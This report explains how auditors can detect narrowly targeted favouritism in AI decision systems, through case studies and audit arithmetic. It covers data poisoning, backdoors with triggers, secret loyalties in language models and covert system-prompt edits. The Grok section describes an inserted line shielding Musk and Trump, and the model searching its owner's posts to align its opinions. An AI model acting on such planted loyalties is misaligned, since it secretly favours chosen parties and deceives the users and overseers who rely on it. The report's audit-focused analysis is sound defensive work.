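# Detecting narrowly targeted favouritism in high-stakes AI decision systems

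## What narrow favouritism is and where a decision system can be altered

Public agencies, banks, employers and courts use software to score grant applications, loan requests, bids for contracts, CVs and other files. Some of this software applies fixed rules, some uses statistical models trained on past cases, and a growing share uses large language models, which read the text of a file and write an assessment. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić, 2025) quotes the OECD's definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The model is only one part of the process that an application goes through. The term "decision system" covers the whole process from input record to final decision, including the data, the model, the rules around the model, the prompts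 and the officials who can overrule it.

Narrow favouritism occurs when a decision system breaks its own stated rules to treat a few specific people or entities (the beneficiaries) better, without disclosing it. For example, suppose a grant programme receives 200,000 applications a year, and twenty of them, or one in 10,000, come from companies tied to one family. Under the published criteria the programme should refuse all twenty, but it approves them. It handles the rest as it always has.

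Writers on corruption and AI mostly worry about scale. Resimić warns that a manipulated system could misallocate resources widely before anyone detects the errors. Transparency International's essay *Bribes for bias* contrasts bribing one official with corrupting an algorithm that affects millions of people. In the grant programme, however, an auditor has to find a tiny amount of tampering within a large volume of honest work.

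### AI in contract and grant awards in 2026

The best-documented recent dispute is over the US Army's choice of a contractor for support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *TRAX International Corporation* (2026), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) ruling on a losing bidder's protest, describes the decision. Evaluators listed strengths and weaknesses in each proposal, and one official, the source selection authority, compared the proposals and chose the winner. Trax bid $420.0 million. Southwest Range Services bid $449.4 million and won because the official judged its proposal technically superior by enough to justify the extra cost. The Army later conceded that it had wrongly assigned Trax a weakness. GAO found that the official's comparison had not relied on that weakness, and it denied the protest on 14 May 2026.

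Trax then sued. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports that the complaint, filed in late July, alleges that the mistaken weakness was an AI hallucination, with invented references to Trax's proposal, and that nobody on the evaluation board checked it. The Army says the deciding official used no AI. Trax says the Army "refused to say" whether the board did, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. Trax alleges error and the use of AI, not that anyone set up a tool to favour the winner, and it had already withdrawn an early claim before GAO that the board's chair was biased against it.

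The Defense Department has disclosed in several recent solicitations that it uses AI to help evaluate bids, according to Washington Technology. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes that use as increasing. In late October 2026 there was still no federal acquisition rule on how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026).

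Research funders are at an earlier stage. *Navigating AI in funding* (2026), from the research assessment reform organisation DORA, summarises meetings of more than 40 representatives and places many organisations in the pilot phase. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes one such pilot, which ran alongside the funder's normal 2025–2026 cycle. The AI system ranked all the applications and wrote detailed reports in two days for roughly $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual process. In a test on more than 200 past applications, it identified the proposals that had won funding about as well as generalist reviewers did. The low cost gives a programme with 200,000 applications a clear reason to try such a system.

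Albania's prime minister says that Diella, a chatbot he elevated to the cabinet in 2025, will eventually help evaluate government tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials of the agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. The accusation does not concern the software, and an IT expert told the broadcaster DW that no public evidence shows Diella making decisions autonomously. Still, the same agency oversees the system, so an auditor of any future tender scoring would have to treat the agency's assurances with some caution.

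### Bias, error, gaming and exemptions

Several ordinary things can look like narrow favouritism from outside, and group bias is the best known. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) describes fair decision-making as the absence of prejudice or favouritism toward "an individual or group" on the basis of inherent or acquired characteristics. Group-fairness tests compare large categories, such as women and men or applicants from different regions, so they don't check for favouritism toward a family that owns a handful of companies, even though the definition covers it. The family's members share a set of names, addresses and company numbers.

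Ordinary error is harder to separate from favouritism, because a single wrong approval looks the same whatever caused it. *Addressing corrupt uses of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 working paper from Transparency International, defines corrupt use as the intentional abuse of AI systems for the private benefit of people entrusted with power, and sets unintended outcomes apart. Transparency International gives the example of procurement software programmed to prioritise certain vendors. Intent is a sound test for a prosecutor, but an auditor rarely sees it at the start. The auditor sees a pattern of wrong decisions that all run in one direction and all involve connected parties. Even that pattern can have an innocent cause. If the family's twenty companies used the same consultant and template, one flaw in how the software reads that template could produce twenty identical mistakes.

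Applicants also game systems. Resimić notes that bidders who learn which indicators trigger a high-risk rating can adjust their bids to avoid it. That may be dishonest, but the system still applies the same rules to everyone, so a stranger who submitted the same file would get the same result, whereas under narrow favouritism the stranger would be refused. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) points out that staff can game a system too, and this internal gaming has had much less attention. The paper describes tax auditors who act on a model's output and whose fraud findings become data for later models. Such staff may distort their records for their own reasons, such as meeting a target, without favouring any particular taxpayer. It becomes narrow favouritism when they distort records in ways that benefit a chosen few.

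A published exemption is the easiest case to clear up. A legislature may excuse flood-hit farms from a turnover test, or reserve money for one named hospital, and the software will then contain an entry that favours the farms or the hospital. The entry is legitimate if it traces back to a public decision. The auditor is looking for entries with no such decision behind them, but these look the same in the code, so the auditor also needs the rulebook.

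### From application to decision

Suppose first that the grant programme uses a scoring model. A company fills in a form and attaches its accounts. Intake software turns these into a record, x, a row of values: turnover, number of staff, years in business, tax debts. Lookups in official registers add more values. The programme has already trained the model on past applications labelled with their outcomes, which fixed its numerical parameters, w. The model computes a score, s = f(x, w). Surrounding code approves the application if s is at least a threshold, t, unless another rule applies, such as a cap per region or a list of exceptions. An official may confirm or overrule the result. The database then stores the outcome, and the payment system acts on the stored entry.

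A language model changes the middle of the chain. Software assembles a prompt, a block of text containing standing instructions, the criteria, the application and often documents fetched by a search tool, such as guidance notes, earlier decisions or background on the company. The model writes an assessment and a grade. More code extracts the grade, applies the threshold and passes the case to an official, who may read only a summary. Plain text that an employee can edit in a minute controls much of the system's behaviour. The model may also give the same application a slightly different grade on a second run.

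### Six places where an alteration can sit

The input record comes first in the chain. If someone has changed the family's turnover figures in x, the model, threshold and code are still in order, and rerunning the system on the stored record will produce the same approval. The evidence lies outside the model. The record may disagree with the submitted accounts or the tax register, or a user account with no reason to touch the file may have edited it after the deadline.

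A decision system can also be altered earlier, through its training data and labels. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Targeted poisoning, the variety closest to narrow favouritism, aims to change the results for a few chosen samples and leave the rest alone. An auditor would find a correctly run training process and a model that matches its documentation. The only evidence would be in the old cases used for training, as labels that the case files do not support or records with no source. In the tax example, staff whose decisions become the next model's labels can influence that model without having access to it.

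Someone can also change the parameters, w, directly. NIST calls this model poisoning and mentions suppliers of model technology as one route. An auditor can check for such a change by comparing digital fingerprints of the model in use and the model that the recorded training run produced. If the supplier altered the model before delivery, the fingerprints will match and the auditor can only examine the model's behaviour. That behaviour may include a backdoor, which *Securing AI Systems* (2025) explains as a planted flaw that produces wrong outputs only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The model performs normally on every other file. The trigger has to reach the model through its input, which helps the auditor. If the family's approvals depend on a trigger, the programme's archive may hold twenty copies of it, though nothing marks them as triggers. In a language model, the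 planted behaviour can be a broader tendency to advance one party's interests, which researchers call a secret loyalty.

An auditor can read the rules, thresholds and exception lists around the model without knowing machine learning. An alteration there might be a line listing a few company numbers, or a lower threshold for a single postcode, with no meeting minutes or regulation to explain it. If the auditor gets access, an alteration is probably easier to spot here than in the other five places. But people who commission an audit of "the AI" may hand over only the model. NIST's taxonomy similarly leaves attacks on the platforms around a model to traditional cybersecurity. A specialist in poisoned models and a specialist in network security could each do a thorough job and still not check the exception list, because each left it to the other.

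In a system built on a language model, prompts and retrieved documents serve partly as rules. The auditor would look for an instruction in use that differs from the approved version, a reference document that nobody admits to writing, or a "priority" description so detailed that only a few companies fit it. Someone can insert such text for one afternoon and then remove it. Unless the system stores the full prompt with each decision, an auditor who arrives months later will not see the inserted text.

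The last places where a decision can be altered are the stored results and human overrides. One sign is a score that contradicts the outcome, as when the model refused the family's applications but the database lists them as "approved". Another is a cluster of overrides by one official that involve related companies and have no recorded reasons. The White Sands dispute shows why records matter at this stage. According to Trax, the documents that the Army produced do not explain whether a board member or an AI tool identified the strengths credited to the winner. If that is right, an outsider who suspects a fault in those findings cannot tell whether to examine the tool or question the people.

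### What an auditor can see, and how often a check is wrong

The standard terms for an auditor's access come from computer security, where they describe what an attacker knows. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, while a black-box attacker can at most submit queries and see the answers. Gray-box covers everything in between. For auditors, black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs, and white-box access means also seeing the model's parameters and internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer). Neither kind of access necessarily includes the exception list or the override log. The public usually has less access than either kind of auditor. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the public typically sees the outputs of these systems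 but not the judgments and compromises that produced them.

An auditor's check can fail by flagging a sound decision, which is a false alarm, or by missing a tampered one. Its detection probability is the chance that it flags a tampered decision. Suppose a check has a detection probability of 90% and raises a false alarm on 1% of sound decisions. In the grant programme it would flag 18 of the family's 20 applications and about 2,000 honest ones, so investigators would open about 112 applications for each tampered one they found. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

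Reading files at random does worse. A sample of 1,000 applications has just under a 10% chance of including any of the twenty, and the auditor would need to draw about 28,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Someone would still have to recognise that a file was one of the twenty.

A weak check can be enough if a single detection opens an investigation. A check that catches each tampered file with a probability of only 10% would catch at least one of twenty about 88% of the time, provided that its misses are independent. They may well not be, because the twenty approvals probably share one cause, and a check that cannot detect that cause will miss them all.

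## Known cases and what exposed them

Detailed public accounts of narrow favouritism in automated systems are rare. The five cases below come from a lottery, a court system, a social network, an organ waiting list and a chatbot. None closely matches the grant programme, and only the organ list ranked people by a statistical score. Still, they offer evidence on where people alter such systems, which checks miss the alteration, and how long detection takes.

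### Hot Lotto: draws that one man could predict

Eddie Tipton ran information security at the Multi-State Lottery Association, an Iowa non-profit that operated games such as Hot Lotto for dozens of US states and built computers that drew the winning numbers. In June 2017 he admitted in court that he had tampered with those computers so that accomplices could claim jackpots in Colorado, Oklahoma, Wisconsin and Kansas (Boshart, *Tipton brothers plead guilty to lottery scam*, 2017). The beneficiaries were his brother Tommy, his best friend Robert Rhodes and a few others.

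According to a New York Times feature republished in the magazine Artful Living, the machines normally started a draw from a Geiger counter reading, which supplied an unpredictable number called the seed. An algorithm then turned the seed into the winning numbers. On three days of the year, if the draw fell on a Wednesday or Saturday evening, Tipton's code supplied a predictable seed instead. For the Hot Lotto draw of 29 December 2010, that cut 10,939,383 possible combinations to a few hundred, few enough to play them all. The alteration was in the program code, much like an exception list with dates in place of company numbers.

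Ordinary testing was unlikely to hit those dates. Wisconsin's Megabucks game held two draws a week, or about 314 between 29 December 2007 and 29 December 2010. Only four met the conditions, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016). An examiner who picked twenty draws at random and reran them with the clock set to the original dates would have had about a 23% chance of including any of the four. Studying the winning numbers would have helped even less, because six numbers from a rigged draw look like any other six.

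The machines had passed review by an outside laboratory, but analysts later found that the altered file on Wisconsin's machines differed from the one the association had submitted for review. How the altered file got there is less clear. Investigators concluded that someone had installed the code after the review, according to NBC Chicago's *Lottery Insider's Brother Arrested in Jackpot-Fixing Scandal*. Rhodes, in a statement to prosecutors under an agreement with them, said Tipton had told him that he put the file in while an external auditor was monitoring online. The file supposedly had the same size and checksum (a short number computed from a file's contents to reveal changes) as the legitimate one. Tipton said he inserted the code only once, and that machines containing it went out across the country after Gaming Laboratories International had approved it. The security writer Bruce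 Schneier (2016), in *Hacking Lottery Machines*, took the news reports to mean that the software gave non-random results only after the audit was over. The file comparison is the firmest evidence here, and it means the laboratory had approved a different program from the one that drew the numbers.

Tipton also reviewed security for lottery games in nearly three dozen states. A Wisconsin official told investigators that Tipton had attended some of that state's regular security audits and had occasional remote access to the machines for maintenance.

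Tipton was exposed by the attempt to collect a prize. On 23 December 2010 he bought a Hot Lotto ticket at a Des Moines petrol station, although his job barred him from playing. Six days later the ticket won $16.5 million. Nobody claimed the money for almost a year. Then a Canadian lawyer phoned with the ticket's serial number and said he had bought it, but the clothes he described did not match the shop's video. He admitted that he was acting for a client who wanted to stay anonymous. Less than two hours before the deadline, a law firm presented the ticket on behalf of a trust. Iowa requires winners to be public, so the lottery refused to pay, and the state opened an investigation.

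That investigation stalled for more than two years. In October 2014 the state released the video, and people who had worked with Tipton at several lotteries recognised his voice. Police arrested him in January 2015. A jury convicted him that July, although prosecutors did not yet have the code. They suggested that he had used a USB stick to install a program that later erased itself. According to the Iowa State University College of Engineering, the judge noted in a pretrial ruling that the association had no way in 2010 to check its system for such hidden software. Tipton had in fact rigged the system by a different method.

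Another tip led to the evidence for the method. A caller from Texas asked the prosecutor whether he knew that Tipton's brother had also won a lottery. Investigators then loaded about 45,000 winning tickets into spreadsheets and looked for names among the brothers' friends and phone contacts. One match was Rhodes, who had won in Wisconsin. Wisconsin had retired its three draw machines in 2013 and kept them in locked storage with their software intact, whereas the drives of Iowa's machines no longer held their data. In January 2016 analysts reported finding the code on the Wisconsin machines. When they recreated the conditions of the four suspect draws, the machines produced exactly the numbers originally drawn.

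The first rigged draw took place in Colorado in November 2005. It took about six years for lottery officials to become suspicious, nine for police to make an arrest and ten for anyone to find the code that rigged the draws. There had been a chance to uncover the fraud in 2006, when a fireworks seller told the authorities that Tommy Tipton wanted to swap about half a million dollars in cash. An FBI agent looked into it and learned that Tommy had won the Colorado lottery and that a friend had claimed the prize to hide it from Tommy's wife. The agent closed the case because the win was real. Nothing in the account suggests that he asked who had programmed the draw.

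In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court threw out the 2015 conviction because the state had spent more than three years on leads it could have pursued earlier, as Laird explains in *Supreme Court's lottery ruling a lesson for Iowa law enforcement* (2017). Six days after the ruling, Tipton pleaded guilty under a wider agreement, and he received a sentence of up to 25 years. In 2020 he sued the state, saying it had pressured him into the plea. His courtroom admission is the main evidence that he wrote the code, and the reproduced draws support it independently. The story of the monitored installation depends on Rhodes's account.

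### Bulgaria: choosing the judge

Bulgarian courts use software to assign cases to judges at random, so that nobody can arrange for a friendly judge. In 2014 each court ran its own local system. The Supreme Judicial Council, which manages the courts, knew that staff might repeat a draw until they got the judge they wanted. The European Commission's monitoring report *Bulgaria* (2015) describes a remedy introduced in 2014, under which the local software would automatically notify the council of every allocation.

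In November 2014 concerns arose about how the Sofia City Court had picked the judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank, the country's fourth largest. The notification for the initial selection never reached the council. The court blamed its internet connection, but the council's check found no evidence for that, according to BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System*. One council member spoke of serious suspicions of manipulation. In December the French ambassador complained on television about a bankruptcy case against subsidiaries of the drinks company Belvedere and questioned how the case had reached its judge, according to BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately*. Judges from several Sofia courts publicly demanded that the City Court's leaders answer for the failures.

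The council then inspected the court. According to the European Commission's *Bulgaria* (2016), the inspectors found irregular allocations and confirmed that people could get round the software. An outside company managed the court's IT system, and the court's own technical staff did not properly control it. These findings show that the system was weak and that allocation rules were broken, but not who arranged the two insolvency allocations, if anyone did, or which party gained. Unlike Tipton's friends, the beneficiaries in the Bulgarian case are therefore only alleged. Any alteration was probably to the allocation procedure or its stored results, since staff can repeat or bypass a draw without changing the code.

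Routine checks had found the weakness beforehand. A March 2013 review revealed serious flaws in the software, but the council did not make fixing them a priority. The Bulgarian Institute for Legal Initiatives, an NGO, visited three courts, including the Sofia City Court, and published its conclusion under the title *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible*. The judicial inspectorate also found irregularities on its visits, though it lacked the expertise to evaluate the software properly. The bank case came about twenty months after the March 2013 review. During that time the council knew manipulation was possible but had no particular allocation that looked manipulated, and it evidently found the general warning easy to put off. Journalists at Bivol later supplied more specific evidence by calculating how improbable one juror's repeated selection was.

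The court's president lost her post in February 2015 in connection with separate charges about surveillance warrants. A disciplinary case over random allocation and poor organisation at the court ended in a three-year demotion, according to BNT's *Former Sofia City Court chief demoted for three years*.

A central system replaced the local ones on 1 October 2015. Court staff logged in with a personal electronic ID, the server recorded every intervention under the user's name, and the results appeared immediately on a public website. In principle, these measures addressed most of what had gone wrong in 2014. In 2020, however, council members sent prosecutors a security audit of the system. The Prosecutor's Office of Bulgaria's *Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opens an investigational proceeding linked to a report* (2020) states that the audit found multiple high-risk vulnerabilities, some of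 which could allow unauthorised changes to allocation data. A user with access to one court could allocate cases in another, whereas under the local systems a dishonest clerk could interfere with only one court's cases.

The auditors also found suspicious activity from some internet addresses in the logs, which they interpreted as attempts to manipulate the system. They could not determine whether these attempts had changed any allocations because they lacked full access to the server and the firewall. On 3 April 2020 a prosecutor and a technical expert went to the council to obtain that access. The prosecutors made their announcement at the start of their investigation, so it is evidence of what the auditors reported, not of anyone's guilt.

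Doubts about allocation continued after the audit. In 2021 the Justice Ministry asked courts and prosecution offices for their internal rules and found that practice still varied, as described in BTA's *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation*. The minister warned that an appeal court might annul a ruling if the panel had not been chosen properly. In January 2024 the Sofia City Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to handle such doubts in a criminal case that a court manager had already allocated. The request, Sofiyski gradski sad (2024), is not a finding that anyone rigged the allocation.

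### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta's case involves many more beneficiaries, and the special treatment was company policy. Facebook and Instagram remove posts that break their published rules, largely with automated tools. Under a programme called cross-check, additional human reviewers examined posts by listed accounts before Meta acted on them. The accounts belonged to politicians, celebrities, business partners and others whom Meta did not want to penalise by mistake. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, using internal documents taken by former employee Frances Haugen, that the programme had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. In a 2019 internal review, the company had already described the practice as "not publicly defensible".

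The Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, published its *Policy Advisory Opinion on Meta's Cross-Check Program* in December 2022. Meta told the Board that decisions on posts by users on the cross-check list took more than five days on average, and the posts normally stayed up in the meantime. One of the Board's examples was the footballer Neymar, who in 2019 posted intimate images of a woman without her consent. Meta eventually removed the post but did not disable his account, which it said was the usual penalty. The Board concluded that the programme seemed designed more to serve business interests than to protect human rights, which was the purpose Meta had claimed for it.

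Cross-check relied on a list in the rules around Meta's moderation tools. Meta's published enforcement figures would not have revealed it, because they average over billions of posts. The Oversight Board had asked about cross-check but had not learned its scale. Facebook told the Board that it applied to only a "small number of decisions", and in 2021 the Board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

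Whether this counts as narrow favouritism is debatable. The programme covered millions of accounts, Meta had mentioned it publicly in 2018, and a second look at a doubtful removal can be reasonable for a journalist or a head of state. But Meta told the public that its rules applied to everyone while it gave certain people a delay, and sometimes a lighter penalty, that others could not get. The case is useful to auditors mainly because it shows that an exception list can have management approval and serve a plausible purpose, yet still contradict the published rules.

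### False readings on the liver waiting list

German hospitals do not choose which of the country's patients receives the next available liver. They send medical data to Eurotransplant, a foundation in the Netherlands that allocates organs for several countries. Since 2006 Eurotransplant has ranked most German liver patients by the MELD score, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months. The standard formula combines three blood values:

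MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine reflects kidney function, bilirubin reflects liver function and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. If the patient has recently had dialysis, the rules set creatinine to 4, its maximum. A patient with a normal creatinine of 1 therefore gains 9.57 × ln(4), or about 13 points. The scale runs from 6 to 40, so one false statement about dialysis could move a patient ahead of many sicker people.

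Staff at the university hospital in Göttingen moved some of their patients up the transplant waiting list by reporting dialysis that had not taken place. The patients who were overtaken were at other hospitals and never learned of it. Eurotransplant's formula was sound and its computers applied it correctly, so rerunning the formula on the stored data would have shown nothing wrong.

In 2011 an anonymous caller alerted the foundation that coordinates organ donation in Germany. The surgeon in the case had joined the hospital in 2008, so the false reports had gone on for at most about three years. The public learned of the affair in July 2012. Until then, the German Medical Association's audit commission had investigated transplant centres when it had grounds for suspicion; inspections without prior suspicion began afterwards. The call led auditors to compare hospital files with what each hospital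 had reported, on a scale nobody had attempted before, and they made quick progress. By September 2013 the commission had examined all 24 of the country's liver programmes and found serious violations at four.

The regional court in Göttingen accepted that Eurotransplant had received false information, but in 2015 it acquitted the surgeon of attempted manslaughter. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the acquittal in 2017. Knowingly sending false patient data was not yet a specific offence when this information was sent; Parliament made it one in 2013.

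### Grok and its owner

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In the incidents described here, it answered questions and did not award money, jobs or anything else, so it was not a decision system. The incidents are still relevant because they involve named people and a system prompt, which holds a chatbot's standing instructions.

In February 2025, about a week after Grok 3's release, users asked it to display its instructions and found a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the line and said that an employee had added it without asking anyone. xAI removed it. The wording is well established, since many people saw it and xAI acknowledged it, but no independent inquiry tested the company's account of who made the change and why. In May, xAI disclosed another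 unauthorised change to the prompt, this time on a political topic, and said that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review. It began publishing the prompts afterwards.

In July 2025, users noticed that when the newly released Grok 4 was asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the behaviour with a question about Israel and Palestine, and found no instruction in the visible system prompt that would explain it. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align with it. If that is right, nobody planted the tendency, and an auditor who looked only for deliberate tampering would have missed it.

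Users caught both the February and the July behaviour within days because Grok revealed its instructions on request and displayed the searches it ran while composing an answer. Applicants to a grant programme would not see this information.

### How discovery happens, and what it leaves out

In all five cases, people outside the technical checks raised the first alarm, rather than a scheduled test of the system's decisions. They were lottery officials who disliked an anonymous claim, judges who spoke to the press, a former employee with documents, an unnamed caller, and curious users. Surveys of workplace fraud also show that tips are the most common way it is discovered. Bulgaria comes closest to an exception because the new control existed to reveal missing notifications, but the council examined the missing notification only after others had questioned the choice of judge.

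Technical work mattered more at the next stage. Investigators used the preserved Wisconsin machines to prove a case that had been circumstantial, and the German auditors found violations well beyond the hospital that the caller had named. Both investigations depended on records kept for other reasons.

These five cases should not be treated as a fair sample, though, because they include only schemes that somebody discovered, and some schemes are much easier to discover than others. Suppose that people have tampered with 100 systems. In 20 of them, the beneficiary has to do something conspicuous, such as claim a jackpot, and half of those cases are discovered. In the other 80, the beneficiary doesn't have to do anything conspicuous, and only one in twenty is discovered. The public would then know of 14 cases, ten of them conspicuous. Someone who studied those 14 would conclude that about 70%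 of tampering involves a conspicuous step, when the true figure is 20%.

The grant programme is one of the systems in which favouritism is hard for outsiders to notice. The family's twenty companies receive the same approval letter as other successful applicants, and a refused applicant has no way to know that a stranger with a similar file was approved. Known cases also tend to understate how long schemes stay hidden, because they exclude those not yet discovered. A scheme that began in 2022 and will take ten years to surface cannot be on any list in 2026, so Hot Lotto's six years before the first suspicion may not be unusually long.

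The selection of cases also makes routine controls look less effective than they are. When a reviewer rejects an unexplained edit before it takes effect, or a clerk decides not to attempt one because the system logs every action, there is usually no scandal and no court file. The five cases are therefore good evidence that particular checks can fail, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often such checks succeed.

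## Why accuracy and group-fairness metrics miss it

Accuracy and the group-fairness metrics average over many decisions, so a handful of altered decisions can move them only slightly. Simple arithmetic gives the upper limit on the change.

### How far twenty decisions can move an average

Accuracy is the share of all n decisions that match the correct answer:

accuracy = correct decisions / n

If someone turns k correct decisions into wrong ones, accuracy falls by k/n. No choice of k decisions can move it further.

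The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' average results, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, define it. If groups A and B have approval rates s_A and s_B, then:

gap = |s_A − s_B|

The gap changes most when all k altered decisions fall in the smaller group. If that is group A, with n_A members, the gap can change by at most k/n_A.

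The impact ratio uses the same two rates but divides them, with the higher rate at the bottom:

impact ratio = s_A / s_B

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact on group A. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) calls the rule the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. If group A is also the smaller group, k wrongful approvals can move the ratio by at most k/(n_A × s_B).

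Suppose the grant programme decides 90% of its 200,000 applications correctly. Group A's 20,000 applicants have an approval rate of 41%, compared with 50% for everyone else, and they include all twenty of the family's companies.

| Metric | Largest shift from 20 altered decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.01 percentage points | 0.07 points |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.1 points | 0.37 points |
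| Impact ratio | 0.002 | 0.007 |

The standard error is the amount by which a figure would typically vary between similar batches of applicants if the system stayed the same. For accuracy it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200,000). All three shifts are much smaller than their standard errors, and the auditor has no untampered version of the year's decisions to compare with. Because group A has the lower approval rate, the family's approvals also raise the impact ratio from 0.820 to 0.822, which makes the system look slightly fairer. Lowering the ratio to 0.8 by approving more people outside group A would take 2,250 additional approvals.

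Real accuracy checks are often weaker than the one in this example, because they use a sample of files. A test set of 5,000 files drawn at random has about a 60% chance of containing none of the family's applications. If the programme takes its "correct answers" from its own stored outcomes, the twenty approvals count as correct and measured accuracy doesn't change.

Deeper access to the model does not solve this problem. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how well an auditor could estimate each one's parity gap. The number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Even with a perfect estimate of the gap, an auditor could not tell that a tenth of a point came from the family.

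### Reading files at random

An auditor could ignore averages and read a random sample of m files. Each altered file has a probability of m/n of being in the sample, so the sample misses any given one with probability 1 − m/n. The chance of including at least one of the k altered files is therefore very close to:

P = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k

With 1,000 files, P is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. Solving for m gives the sample needed for a chosen P:

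m = n × (1 − (1 − P)^(1/k))

A 95% chance takes about 27,800 files, which would keep about eight people busy for a year at half an hour per file.

Both figures assume that the reader recognises every altered file. If the reader recognises only half of them, the 95% sample doubles to about 55,600. Altered files are likely to be hard to recognise, because 1,000 files from a 90% accurate system would also contain about 100 unintended mistakes.

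Financial auditors use similar arithmetic in discovery sampling. The auditor picks a rate of irregularities that would be serious, say 1% of invoices, and draws enough items to be likely to see at least one if the true rate is that high. About 300 items give a 95% chance at a 1% rate, even in a very large set of invoices, and a single irregularity is enough to start a fuller investigation. This works well for fairly common faults. In the grant programme, an auditor who read 300 randomly chosen files and found no tampering could be 95% confident that fewer than about 2,000 decisions were altered, but the sample would have only a 3% chance of including any of the family's twenty. An auditor with a reason to pick particular files, such as a shared address, can have a much better chance of finding them than random sampling gives.

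### Smaller groups

Checking smaller groups might reveal favouritism toward a family that metrics for large groups miss. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population split evenly by race and sex, in which a classifier approves exactly the black men and the white women. Men, women, black people and white people each have a 50% approval rate, yet the classifier rejects every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering and propose checking a large collection of subgroups defined by combinations of attributes.

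Finer divisions do reveal real problems. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied about 4 million applications screened by pymetrics, which assesses job applicants through online games. Every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8 across all applications, but 136 of the 772 positions with enough data showed adverse impact on Black applicants when analysed separately. That number fell to 82 after a standard correction for false alarms from running many tests.

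Dividing a process by stage can also help reveal disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women were 51.5% of registered jobseekers and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for full-time jobs, the impact ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.758.

These studies found disadvantages that affected many people. The subgroup test that Kearns and colleagues propose multiplies a group's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. The system passes if this product is no more than a chosen tolerance for every group tested. With a tolerance of 0.001, the approval rate for a group of 20,000 applicants, a tenth of the total, could differ from the overall rate by at most one percentage point. The family makes up 0.0001 of the applicants. If its approval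 rate is 100% and the overall rate is about 50%, its product is 0.00005, a twentieth of the tolerance, so the test would not flag it. The test gives small groups little weight because estimates for them are unreliable.

The auditor could lower the tolerance, but would soon run out of data. The paper's statistical guarantee covers every group in the collection at once, and the number of files it requires grows with one over the square of the permitted error. An error of 0.00005 requires on the order of 400 million files, or 2,000 years of applications. The guarantee is conservative, and an auditor who already suspected the family would need far fewer files. If each company had an independent 50% chance of approval, all twenty would be approved only about once in a million times.

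Without a suspect, the auditor has to search many possible groups, such as companies that share an owner, an address, a bank or a consultant. If half of all applications are approved, about one in a million unconnected groups of twenty companies would have a perfect record by luck. Smaller groups are worse, since one in eight groups of three would. A single company with one application has an approval rate of either 0% or 100%, which can't show whether the system favoured it. At the extreme, as Kearns and colleagues point out, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the "group" of people it misjudged.

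A fairness audit can detect favouritism towards a group under common ownership only if that group is among those it checks. Kearns and colleagues define groups by protected attributes such as race and sex, not common ownership. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find an unfairly treated subgroup in every case, even when the groups are defined by simple combinations of attributes. However, ordinary learning methods did work on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

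### Similar people, similar results

Individual fairness comes closer to the actual wrong. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require a classifier to treat any two similar people similarly. They write this as:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, M(x) gives the probabilities of each outcome for applicant x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If a stranger and one of the family's companies have identical files, d is zero, so the system has to give them the same chance of approval. Dwork and colleagues also show that a system can have equal group averages and still be "blatantly unfair" to an individual.

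To use the rule, the auditor needs the measure d, and Dwork and colleagues describe justifying its availability as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. For grants, someone would have to decide how much weight to give a difference in turnover relative to a difference in tax debt. Even among 200,000 applicants, there may also be no refused company whose accounts closely resemble those of a particular approved one.

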